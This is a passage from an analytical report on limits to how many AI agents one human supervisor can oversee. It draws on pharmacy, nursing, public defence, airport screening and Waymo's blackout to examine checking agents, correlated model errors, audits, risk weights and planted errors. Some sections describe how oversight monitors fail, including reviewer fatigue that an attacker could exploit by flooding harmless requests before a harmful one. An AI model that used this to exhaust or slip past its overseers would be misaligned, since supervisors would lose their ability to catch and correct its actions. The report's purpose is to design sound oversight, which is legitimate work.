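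But a higher ratio doesn't guarantee that the pharmacist will spend the time saved on patients. Koehler and Brown describe a British article which warned that wider roles for technicians will put pharmacists under more pressure unless pharmacists are paid for clinical services. A pharmacy paid by the prescription has a reason to use three technicians to fill more prescriptions. The pharmacist then has more clinical reviews to do and remains responsible for the work of three people instead of one.

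California tried to reduce this risk by having the pharmacist in charge set the ratio. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025), that pharmacist must use independent professional judgement, stay within the maximum, and provide enough staff to prevent fatigue and distraction. Nobody else may interfere with these decisions. A pharmacist may also refuse to supervise a second technician, and the employer may not punish the refusal, though the wording doesn't mention a third. How well this works will depend on whether pharmacists are willing to turn down technicians their employer wants to schedule.

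### A checking agent at the refund desk

Arrangement D at the refund desk uses tiered delegation, in which agents check other agents and the supervisor sees only the cases that the checking agents don't settle. Here the checking agent settles 20 of the 30 escalations, so the supervisor's load falls from 294 minutes to 174, or from 14.7 minutes to 8.7 for each of the 20 original agents. If the cap fully reflected this reduction, it would rise from 28 agents to 48 (420 ÷ 8.7).

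With 28 agents in arrangement A, the desk would handle 840 claims a shift, and no person would look at about 718 of them. With 48 agents in arrangement D, it would handle 1,440, and no person would look at about 1,279. The supervisor would be equally busy in both cases.

The saving may also be smaller than the example suggests. We assumed that every escalation takes six minutes, but a checking agent will probably settle the easy ones. If the 20 it settles would have taken four minutes each and the other ten take ten minutes each, the supervisor's load falls only to 214 minutes, and full credit would allow 39 agents.

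A more basic problem is that arrangement D delegates the opposite kind of work from tech-check-tech. Pharmacies give technicians the routine comparison and keep doubtful cases for the pharmacist, whereas at the refund desk the checking agent handles doubtful claims while the supervisor still spot-checks routine ones.

In an arrangement closer to the pharmacy's, the agent would check all 570 routine claims for the right customer, amount and receipt. The supervisor would decide all 30 escalations and audit 5% of the agent's checks, or about 29.

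| Per shift | A: no checking agent | D: agent settles escalations | Agent checks routine claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations the supervisor decides | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Routine claims the supervisor checks | 57 | 57 | 29 |
| Routine claims an agent checks | 0 | 0 | 570 |
| Supervision time | 294 minutes | 174 minutes | 238 minutes |
| Agents that would fill 420 minutes | 28 | 48 | 35 |

The 238 minutes don't include the time the supervisor spends on mistakes the checking agent finds. Suppose the original agents get 12 of the routine claims wrong, and the checking agent catches nine and refers them to the supervisor. At six minutes each, they add 54 minutes and bring the load to 292, almost the same as without a checking agent. But the desk has stopped nine wrong refunds, while the supervisor's 57 spot checks would on average have covered about one of the 12 mistakes. A cap that gave credit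 only for time saved would reward arrangement D but not the better check.

If the cap counts only the agents that report directly to the supervisor, each added tier weakens it further. With a limit of 20 at each level, one supervisor could have 400 agents in the second tier and 8,000 in the third. Each tier could settle most of the escalations it received, so the number reaching the supervisor might hardly grow.

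Somebody still has to answer for what the lower tiers decide. A California pharmacist remains directly responsible for the conduct of the technicians they supervise. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) raise two unsettled questions about agents in *Law at the Speed of AI*: what the chain of command among them is, and how an organisation should resolve conflicts between them. In arrangement D, one agent doubts a claim and another approves it, and the supervisor is answerable for the disagreement even though it never reached a person. A rule could at least require the log to show both decisions and the supervisor's name.

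### When checkers make the same mistakes

Layers of checking reduce errors quickly if each layer misses different ones. The number that gets past two checks is:

errors left = errors made × share the first check misses × share of those that the second check also misses

The second check's ordinary miss rate can replace the last term only if the two checks fail independently. In the refund example, a checking agent that misses a quarter of the 12 wrong refunds each shift leaves three. A second, independent check that also misses a quarter leaves an average of 0.75 per shift, or three wrong refunds every four shifts.

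Now suppose that two of the 12 errors come from an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy, which every instance of the model misreads in the same way. No checking agent built on that model notices either error. Each agent also misses one of the other ten errors at random. In a test, each checking agent would still miss three of the 12 errors.

| Checks | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if they share the misreading |
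|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Three | 0.19 | 2.01 |

When the checking agents share the misreading, the second check misses 70% of the errors the first one missed, and adding more checks never brings the total below two. An employer who tested each checking agent separately and multiplied the results would expect only about a third as many errors as actually get through.

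Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

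Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They also found that a model used as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Both studies are a reason not to assume by default that agents make mistakes independently. But they predate the models now in use and mostly measured answers to test questions, so they don't show how strongly agents' mistakes would correlate at a refund desk.

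Buying the checking agent from another developer may therefore help less than an employer hopes, and giving that agent different evidence may help more. If it reads only the original agent's summary, it will miss whatever the summary left out, but it might notice the omission if it retrieves the receipt and the payment record itself. A simple script could compare the refund with the price paid without interpreting the policy, so it would not misread it.

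Pharmacy Times explains that people are significantly better at finding others' mistakes than their own, partly because they see what they expect to see. A fresh instance of the model that wrote a decision has no memory of writing it, which may remove some of that bias. But it has the same training, so as a checker it is somewhere between a colleague and the person who made the mistake.

A person can share the agents' blind spots too. If the supervisor also misunderstands the ambiguous sentence, their audit will confirm the wrong refunds. Customer complaints, or a review by whoever wrote the policy, might be the only way to find the errors.

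### How many cases to audit

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If a checking agent decides a share *p* of its cases wrongly, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 audited cases without an error, for example, the employer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The table applies the rule to the 20 escalations that the checking agent settles each shift in arrangement D.

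| Cases audited, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Shifts needed if the supervisor audits all 20 | Shifts needed at 5%, or one a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 | 3,000 |

Auditing all 20 at six minutes each takes 120 minutes, the same time the checking agent was supposed to save. Auditing one a shift takes little time, but the developer will probably replace the model before the employer learns much about it. The practical choice is to audit everything at first and reduce the share as evidence accumulates, much as Wisconsin did with its technicians.

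Even Wisconsin's 1,000 prescriptions were too few to prove 99.8% accuracy in this sense. A technician with a perfect score could still have had a true error rate of 0.3%, and one who just passed, with two errors, could have had a rate of about 0.6%. Proving a rate below 0.2% would take 1,500 prescriptions without an error. The daily audits were therefore essential evidence, because they kept adding cases after the technician had qualified.

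The rule also holds only if the supervisor recognises every error. If the supervisor catches only half of them, 300 clean audits are evidence of an error rate below 2%, not below 1%. The audited cases must be a random sample too. A shop that let its agents choose which claims to show the supervisor could collect thousands of clean audits and learn almost nothing about its error rate.

Planting errors provides evidence faster than waiting for them to occur naturally. To show that a checker catches at least 95% of errors, an employer needs to plant about 60, and the checker must catch them all. At a filling error rate of 0.05%, close to the highest that Spencer Hospital reported, technicians would have to fill about 120,000 items to produce 60 errors naturally. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and an employer who knows about only one kind of mistake will plant only that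 kind.

### Credit for a checking agent

The pharmacy experience suggests when a cap could reasonably allow more agents per supervisor because another agent checks their work. The check should be narrow enough to have a right answer, and doubtful cases should still go to a person. The employer should measure the share of planted errors that the checking agent catches, testing the version in use, and a person should keep auditing a random sample. After an update to the model or its instructions, the extra allowance would be suspended until the employer repeated the test.

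The cap should also leave the supervisor enough spare time to take over if the checking agent fails. In Wisconsin, a pharmacy without a qualified technician went back to having the pharmacist check everything. A supervisor with 48 agents in arrangement D could not do the same, because without the checking agent, the 48 agents would need about 706 minutes of supervision in a shift with 420 available. The shop would have to switch off 20 of them immediately. A regulator could allow the extra agents only if the software stops them automatically when the checking agent fails.

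The regulator could be more cautious and give only partial credit. If the supervisor re-examined five of the 20 settled escalations each shift, the load would be 204 minutes, and the same calculation would allow 41 agents instead of 48. The regulator could then grant half of the increase over 28, for a cap of 34.

The case against giving any credit is that employers could then use a safety measure to get permission for more output. An employer would gain most from a checking agent that settled as many escalations as possible, and the supervisor's log would look the same whether the agent settled them well or badly. An inspector could confirm that an employer had run a test with planted errors, but would struggle to judge whether the errors were realistic. The supervisor would also see fewer ordinary cases and might gradually lose the experience needed to audit them.

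Refusing credit also has a drawback. An employer at the limit will remove a checking agent that takes up a place under the cap and earns no credit, even though automated checks can outperform people, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed.

A regulator could avoid both problems by leaving checking agents out of the count without raising the cap. The refund desk could then add a checking agent to its 20 agents without using a place under the cap, and the supervisor would keep the time saved. This is easier to defend than full credit while little is known about how often a checking agent and the agents it checks fail together.

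Employers would respond by labeling more of their agents as checkers, so the exemption would need a strict definition. The exemption could be limited to agents that can block a decision or send it to a person, but have no permission to make payments or write to customers. The agent that checks routine claims would qualify, but the checking agent in arrangement D would count as an ordinary agent because it settles claims itself.

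## Weighting work by supervision time and by risk

A count of payments gives a £20 refund the same place under a cap as a £20,000 one. A regulator could correct this by giving each kind of item a weight, as US cytology rules do when they count a slide as 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The weighted workload is the number of items of each kind times that kind's weight, added up over all the kinds and held below a limit:

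weighted workload = n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + … ≤ limit

Here n₁ is the number of items of the first kind in a given period, and w₁ is the weight of each one.

At the refund desk, escalations take the supervisor six minutes each, spot checks take two, and claims that nobody looks at take none. With these minutes as weights, the workload is 30 × 6 + 57 × 2 + 513 × 0, or 294 minutes, and the limit is the 420 minutes the supervisor has available. The total is the same in arrangements A, B and C because it counts only the supervisor's work, however the shop divides the agents.

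But the 513 unseen claims have a time weight of zero whether they pay out £20 or £20,000 each, so the rule also needs a risk weight. An item's time weight is the number of minutes of supervision it needs. Its risk weight is the probability that it is wrong, times the harm if the error passes unnoticed. Gaube and colleagues also separate harm from time, since they judge oversight by the harm it prevents and treat the time available as one of the organisational conditions for it. The phrase "risk-weighted workload" is ambiguous because it could mean either weight or their product.

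### One score for two quantities

Suppose an agent has to delete an old customer database. A supervisor can confirm in two minutes that it has picked the right one. There is a 1% chance that it has picked the wrong one, which would cost £300,000, so the risk weight is £3,000. Multiplying this by the two minutes of supervision gives a score of 6,000.

Other agents rewrite 600 product descriptions. Each description takes ten minutes to check, and one in ten contains a mistake that costs £10 to fix, so each has a risk weight of £1 and a score of 10. Their total score is also 6,000.

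The deletion needs two minutes of a supervisor's time and the descriptions need 100 hours. An employer that saw only the score could not tell how many supervisors to hire or how much it could lose. Somebody should check the deletion every time, but 100 hours is a lot to spend preventing £600 of expected harm.

Multiplication is more useful for estimating how long a single item takes. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes scoring submissions to patent offices, courts and journals by features a computer can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. An examiner may have to compare every claim with every reference, so the work can grow with the product of the two counts. The formula still matters a great deal. Suppose application A has twice the usual number of all three features, while B has ten times the usual number of one and a fifth of the usual number of the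 other two.

| Formula | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three ratios | 6 | 10.4 |
| Multiply them | 8 | 0.4 |
| Multiply them, counting any ratio below 1 as 1 | 8 | 10 |

Plain multiplication makes B look almost effortless because its short parts cancel out the long one. Naito prefers the last formula but says nobody has yet validated this kind of score against actual review times. Each institution would have to fit the formula to its own records, and should add the features together if that fits better. An employer could do the same with the supervisor's logs, using features such as the number of documents behind each claim.

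A single score also gives little help to the person who has to act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer who receives only a risk score must either repeat the work of finding the problem or trust the software that produced the score. A reviewer who can see that a payment is large, irreversible and going to a new recipient knows what to check.

### Two limits at the refund desk

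The alternative to a single score is to set separate limits on supervision minutes and on unreviewed exposure, which is the sum of the risk weights of all items that go through without human review.

Suppose that six of the desk's 600 claims are for £20,000 and the rest are for £20. Of the payments that nobody reviews, 1% are wrong, and the shop loses the full amount of each wrong payment, so the risk weights are £200 for a large claim and 20p for a small one. We assume for now that the supervisor notices every error in the cases they see. Neither the agents nor the spot checks select claims by amount, so on a typical shift the supervisor sees only one of the six large claims. The other five contribute £1,000 of exposure, and the 508 unseen small claims contribute £101.60.

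The table applies limits of 350 minutes and £200 a shift. In the third row, the supervisor also spends six minutes checking each of the five large claims that would otherwise go through unseen.

| | Minutes | Unreviewed exposure | Minutes × exposure | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims £20, usual checks | 294 | £103 | 30,000 | Yes |
| Six claims of £20,000, usual checks | 294 | £1,102 | 324,000 | No, too much exposure |
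| Six claims of £20,000, all checked | 324 | £102 | 33,000 | Yes |
| All claims £20, every claim checked | 1,320 | £0 | 0 | No, too many minutes |

Half an hour of extra checking removes 91% of the exposure. Multiplying the two quantities makes the last row look safest, even though its work would take the supervisor 22 hours and the shift is eight hours long.

Adding minutes and pounds together would be no better, because the shop could improve its score by removing its only supervisor. With only £20 claims, the desk would score 397. Without the supervisor, the minutes would fall to zero. If the agents then got one in five of the 30 doubtful claims wrong, those claims would have an exposure of £120 and the other 570 would have £114, so the score would fall to 234. With two separate limits, the exposure of £234 would put the desk over the £200 allowed.

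In arrangement D, a checking agent settles 20 of the escalations, which reduces the supervisor's load to 174 minutes regardless of how accurate the agent is. Its accuracy does affect exposure, which the second limit caps. If the agent gets 5% of those escalations wrong, exposure rises by £20 and the desk stays within the limit. If it gets 30% wrong, exposure rises by £120 and the desk exceeds the limit. The employer would need an audit to find out the error rate.

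Reid and colleagues propose something close to this design, with a maximum review load for each reviewer in each risk tier over a set period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. An automated policy would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and a person would handle those that are irreversible, novel or likely to have a large effect. These limits protect the attention available for each tier, but they don't account for the total harm that could come from the actions the automated policy allows.

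### How much review an item needs

Assuming that a supervisor notices every error is too generous. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and assumes that each unit of review removes a constant share of the remaining risk, so the first minutes catch the easy errors and later ones catch less. If every two minutes of checking halves the remaining risk, the first two minutes on a £20,000 payment remove £100 of exposure, the next two £50 and the next two £25. On a £20 payment, the first two minutes remove 10p.

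A time weight therefore depends on how much risk the employer will accept. Six minutes on each of the six large payments would leave £25 of risk on each, or £150 in all. Adding the £102 from unseen small claims would put the third row of the table over its limit, so the shop would have to allow about eight minutes for each large payment. In the *Queue & AI* model, the worker checks a draft only if its apparent risk is high enough, because every minute spent on one draft delays the rest of the queue.

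Time weights also have to cover false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces one false alarm in 100 actions and 10,000 in a million. At the refund desk, such a monitor would flag about 72 of the 7,200 actions in a shift. At two minutes each, these alarms would add 144 minutes and bring the supervisor's load to 438 minutes, more than the time available.

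Risk weights are harder to choose than time limits. A regulator can work out a limit on minutes from the length of a shift, but a limit on exposure depends on how much undetected harm people are willing to accept. The employer shouldn't decide that when the harm falls on customers or strangers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. Turan set the penalty for a missed catastrophe at 50 and for a needless interruption at 1. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

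Very different risks can also have the same expected harm. One payment of £20,000 has the same expected loss, £200, as a thousand payments of £20. The small payments will cost the shop about ten refunds, while the large one will probably cost it nothing but could cost it £20,000. A shop may be able to absorb either loss, but a hospital could not absorb losing its only copy of its patient records, however unlikely that was. For such actions, a rule should require a person's approval every time rather than rely on total expected harm.

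### How hospitals score patients

Hospitals have used time weights for decades. A plain nurse-to-patient ratio assumes that the workload is spread equally among nurses, as Kushemererwa, Davis and colleagues (2020) note in *The Association between Nursing Skill Mix and Mortality*. An acuity system instead scores how much nursing each patient needs.

One such system, used in intensive care, is the Nursing Activities Score. *Adaptation of the Nursing Activities Score in Latvia* describes the original 2003 version as a list of 23 items, covering work such as monitoring, hygiene, moving the patient, supporting the family and administration. Each item is weighted by the percentage of one nurse's time it takes. One nurse can look after two patients whose items total 60 and 35, but not two patients at 60 each, even though a ratio of one nurse to two patients would allow both pairings.

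Simpler systems put patients into levels. *Nursing Workload in Systemic Anti‐Cancer Therapy Day Units* describes a 2004 model that sorts patients into six levels by the time their care takes and adds up the levels to get a nurse's workload. Three patients at level 2 then count the same as one at level 6, which is right only if a level 6 patient takes three times as long as one at level 2.

*Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* used ten equally weighted yes-or-no items and grouped the totals into three levels. A patient with three items ticked was in the lowest level, and a fourth moved the patient to the middle level. The form had an internal consistency of 0.97 out of 1, meaning that the items tended to rise and fall together. That is no evidence that the score matches the time nurses spend, so the researchers also observed nurses on all three shifts to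 estimate care time.

Timing the work takes a lot of effort. In *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward*, two trained observers with stopwatches timed each nursing activity seven times in a Chinese hospital. Even careful observation can miss the cases that matter most. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* used a system with four patient groups, but the wards had no patients from the fourth group during the study, so the researchers had to leave it out. An employer who timed supervisors for a fortnight could likewise have no figure for the rarest and most serious escalations.

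Who fills in the form also matters. A nurse completes the Nursing Activities Score for every patient once a day, or twice if shifts last 12 hours. The nurse knows the patient best but has a reason to score high if a higher total brings more staff, while a manager with a budget has a reason to score low. Supervisors and employers would have the same conflicting incentives. Software could fill in the facts about each claim from the logs, and the supervisor could add a note where a claim took much longer than its weight implied. Someone independent would then have to settle any disagreement between the two.

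### Hours per case in public defence

American public defenders, the lawyers the state provides for defendants who cannot afford one, had flat annual caseload limits for 50 years. A national commission set the limits in 1973 at 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer, with a murder counting the same as a minor felony. Stephen Hanlon, a lawyer who worked on the replacement limits, has said that the old figures were not based on any data or method.

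The replacement is the National Public Defense Workload Study of 2023, by the RAND Corporation (a research institute), the National Center for State Courts, an American Bar Association committee and Hanlon's law firm. They reviewed 17 state-level studies and convened a panel of 33 experts. The panel used the Delphi method, in which members give their own estimates, see how the group answered, and revise until they reach a consensus.

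The panel set hours for 11 types of case. It allotted 13.5 hours to a probation or parole violation, 35 to a low-level felony and 248 to a murder. In a working year of 2,080 hours, a lawyer could handle 59 low-level felonies or eight murders. The 150 felonies allowed under the old limit would take 5,250 hours, or two and a half years of work, even if they were all low-level.

If lawyers have too many cases, timing them shows how long they spend when rushed, and a limit based on those times would make the rush permanent. The panel avoided this problem by estimating how long a reasonably effective defence should take. Supervisors of AI agents could be rushed in the same way, so a regulator should not base the weights on the time they currently spend.

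However, the experts came largely from the profession that would benefit from lower caseloads, and their consensus is weaker evidence than a comparison of results for defendants. The hours also weight cases only by time. A murder case has a higher weight than a low-level felony because it takes more work. Work and risk rise together in criminal defence, but the database deletion shows that they need not do so for agents.

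In public defence, the prosecutor decides the charge, so a defender's office cannot make its caseload look lighter or heavier by choosing the case type. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI agents. At the refund desk, the shop would label its own work unless the rule gave that job to someone else.

### How operators could defeat the weights

The easiest trick is to label a risky item as safe. If the shop recorded its £20,000 refunds as "account corrections", a class with a weight of 20p, its reported exposure would fall from £1,102 to £103, though it would pay out the same amount. It might not even have to lie, because reviewers can disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52,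 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were simulated, but people would probably disagree too, and an employer could choose a lenient assessor.

An outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, could set the weights from facts that the payment service records, such as the amount and whether the payment is reversible. But an outsider knows the work less well and responds more slowly when it changes. Operators also adapt to whatever the outsider measures. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

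Splitting an item can lower its total weight when a rule puts items into bands. Suppose payments under £1,000 have a flat weight of 20p and a £20,000 refund has a weight of £200. The shop could pay the refund as 40 payments of £500, for a total weight of £8. A weight proportional to the amount would remove the incentive, since the 40 payments would count as £5 each, or £200 in total. But an employer would probably still want a person to approve payments above some threshold, and splitting would get round that.

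The countermeasure is to add up linked payments before applying the threshold, for instance all refunds to one customer within 30 days. This would catch some innocent cases. A school that returned 60 items at £20 each would reach £1,200 and need a check. The shop would also have to record each customer's refunds, and could still miss payments to several accounts belonging to the same person.

An employer short of supervision minutes could instead set its agents to escalate less. Halving the 30 escalations would save 90 minutes a shift, but the agents would then decide 15 more claims themselves. If they got one in five of those wrong, the true exposure from those claims would be £60. A formula that assumed the ordinary 1% error rate would record only £3.

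Mandatory random review would reveal this eventually. The error rate among claims that the agents settle alone would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. To be reasonably sure of a change that small, the supervisor would need to check around 3,000 claims, which would take more than 50 shifts at 57 claims a shift. The checks already take 114 minutes a shift, and doubling them would use up nearly all the supervisor's spare time. Checking more of the claims that look doubtful would be quicker, provided somebody other than the shop chooses them.

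Escalating every action can also let more dangerous actions through. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a reviewer is fully reliable for 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. The share of dangerous actions that got through was lowest, at 42%, when the guard escalated 64% of all actions, and it was 57% when the guard escalated every action. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Because the fatigue was assumed rather than observed in people, the results show that an intermediate escalation rate could be best, but not what that rate is.

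The last way for a shop to game the weights is to measure them in a quiet month. Suppose that in the weeks after Christmas one claim in 12 is doubtful, instead of one in 20, and each takes eight minutes instead of six. The 50 escalations would take 400 minutes and the spot checks another 110, so a desk that planned for 294 minutes would need 510. A regulator could set the measuring dates to include the busiest weeks, but the shop would then pay for more supervision than it needed for most of the year.

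A fixed reference period prevents a slower kind of drift. Naito warns that if a score compares each submission with the current average, the standard rises as AI makes every submission longer, and in time nothing looks unusual. The reference period should therefore stay the same until the institution announces a revision. Vendors update agents often, so the regulator would have to revise the period fairly frequently.

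Naito also offers a safeguard that works when the weights are wrong. The institution limits the time reviewers actually spend, for example to 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. If an item takes longer than its weight predicted, the reviewers finish fewer items instead of working longer. This protects the reviewers but not the people in the queue, which keeps growing if work arrives faster than the reviewers can finish it. The safeguard would also fail if the employer responded by pressing supervisors to hurry. Naito cites evidence that when patent examiners get a promotion that reduces their time per application, they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

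### Reserve for simultaneous failures

Average supervision time does not show when many agents need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog that delayed responses and added to the congestion.

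City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

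Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre on technology, some of the stuck cars were blocking others. Freeing one could require moving another first, so the number of stuck cars understated how hard the remote staff's job was.

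Something similar could happen at the refund desk if the payment service changed its format and all 20 claims in progress reached the supervisor together. At six minutes each, they would take 120 minutes. If this happened once in 50 shifts, it would raise the average supervision time per shift by only 2.4 minutes, from 294 to 296.4. An employer who treated the agents as independent, with a one-in-twenty chance of escalation for each claim, would expect five or more of the 20 to escalate together about once in 13 shifts, and all 20 practically never.

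To plan for such an event, the employer has to decide how soon the supervisors must clear the cases. Their free time before that deadline has to cover the sudden work, which sets a maximum for how busy they can be on an ordinary day:

maximum utilisation = 1 − (simultaneous cases × minutes per case) ÷ (supervisors × minutes until the deadline)

With one supervisor and a four-hour deadline, this is 1 − 120 ÷ 240, or 50%. The desk could then plan for only 210 minutes of ordinary supervision a shift, and would have to cut its intake from 600 claims to about 430. The calculation assumes that ordinary cases are spread evenly, so the desk would need a further margin to keep everyday queues short.

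Sharing supervisors between desks helps only if the desks do not fail at the same time. The table gives the maximum utilisation for one supervisor and for three who help one another, each with a desk of 20 agents.

| Deadline | One supervisor | Three supervisors, one desk fails | Three supervisors, all desks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Impossible | 33% | Impossible |
| 2 hours | 0% | 67% | 0% |
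| 4 hours | 50% | 83% | 50% |

If all three desks use the same agents and the same payment service, the last column applies, and the two extra supervisors add no reserve. An employer could run different agents on different desks, but the change in the payment format might still confuse all the agents.

A shared cause can also make the work quicker. If the supervisor needed 30 minutes to find the fault and then one minute for each claim, the 20 claims would take 50 minutes instead of 120. With a two-hour deadline, the maximum utilisation would rise from zero to 58%. The deadline can be longer if agents can pause safely, which is easier for an agent handling a refund than for a car at a junction. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. It has since changed the software so that the cars receive information about power cuts and can cross dark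 junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests in the next blackout, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without a person, and a limit on unreviewed exposure would have to count those decisions.

The worst simultaneous failure may not produce any escalations. If a faulty update made every refund payment wrong, the agents would carry on as usual, and the desk would pay out an average of £16,485 in an hour, including £15,000 on the large claims. The ordinary exposure figure does not capture this risk, because it assumes only 1% of payments are wrong. A regulator could set an additional limit on how much the agents could pay out before anyone noticed a fault. If every £20,000 payment had to wait for a person's approval, and that person caught the fault, the loss in the first hour would fall to £1,485.

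## Fixed ceilings, individual limits and tests of the supervisor

After choosing a unit, such as claims handled per shift, a regulator still has to decide whether and how to set a limit. It could set one ceiling for everybody, or set a ceiling and have somebody choose a limit below it for each supervisor. It could also set no number and require supervisors to show in tests that they catch enough errors.

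A single ceiling is the easiest to write, but supervisors differ. The refund desk's supervisor spends 294 minutes on 600 claims. A new colleague who took 50% longer on each case would need 441 minutes, but only 420 are available in a shift. A limit of 400 claims would keep the new colleague as busy as the current supervisor.

The EU's aviation security rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), allowed one handler to lead at most two explosive detection dogs in the version in force in January 2020. The dog and handler also had to be approved, both individually and as a team, and renew their approval at least every 12 months. Random exercises on duty tested whether the dog still found explosives. A similar rule for agents could require supervisors to be approved to work with a particular version of an agent, and approved again after each major update.

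### Who sets the lower limit

In cytology, a laboratory's own supervisor sets individual limits in addition to the fixed ceiling. In California pharmacies, the pharmacist in charge similarly sets the ratio within the state's maximum.

In both cases, the person who chooses the lower limit usually works for the business that has to pay for it. If the refund shop had two new supervisors and 1,200 claims a shift, and limited each supervisor to 400, it would have to hire a third at £200 a shift. One inspector estimated that laboratories put 95% to 99% of screeners at the legal maximum. This suggests that few people resist the pressure to avoid such costs, although many of those screeners may have been good enough for the maximum.

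California's ban on interfering with the pharmacist's decision helps those willing to say no to their employer, but the employer can still look for somebody more agreeable when it next fills the post. A rule could instead make the low limit the default, as New York's cytology standards have done by requiring a laboratory's director to approve anything above the general limit. An employer who wants a higher limit then has to produce evidence.

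### Planting errors in the work

The evidence could come from planted errors. Someone who does not supervise claims at the refund desk would write false claims, each with an error that is clear under the shop's policy, such as a receipt for a different product. Each shift, the software would add five of these, without warning, to the 57 claims the supervisor spot-checks. It would record the supervisor's answer, reveal the error immediately afterwards and block payment on every false claim.

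After 20 shifts the supervisor would have seen 100 planted errors and spent ten minutes a shift on them. If the supervisor had caught too few, the permitted load would fall, say from 600 claims a shift to 500, and the count would start again. The software should also add some correct claims, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The result applies only to claims that the supervisor opens. A supervisor who opens a tenth of the routine claims and catches 90% of the errors in them stops about 9% of all errors in routine claims. To measure the whole desk, the shop would have to plant errors among all 570 routine claims and count how many errors went through unnoticed.

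A rule that required only a catch rate would still need a counting unit, even though splitting or merging agents would not affect that rate. A test shows how well somebody supervised at the load they had at the time. An employer could double the load the day after a good result, and the next result would be 20 shifts away. The rule would therefore have to limit how much the load could rise between tests, perhaps to 10%, and measuring that rise would require a unit.

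### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used this method for many years. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images that security screeners inspect. Some systems add a threat to the image of a passenger's bag, while others show a complete image of a bag that is not there. Under the 2020 version of the EU rules, the screener got no warning, and the system had to identify each screener and keep individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities had to check regularly that the system worked properly and its images were realistic and up to date.

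One reason for planting threats is that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image, answered "nothing there" faster and became less willing to report a target.

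Better agents could therefore make supervisors worse at catching the errors that remain. If 2% of routine refunds are wrong, a supervisor who spot-checks 57 per shift will see about one error each shift. If only 0.2% are wrong, the supervisor will see one about every nine shifts. Planting errors would keep them from becoming this rare, so it might improve attention as well as measure it. The measured catch rate might then not hold after the employer stopped planting errors.

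*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether the scores reflect real detection ability. It analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners with better scores also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study cited in the paper found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

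The scores are better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from an airport where the usual catch rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot than real threats, so the catch rate for real threats was probably below 88%.

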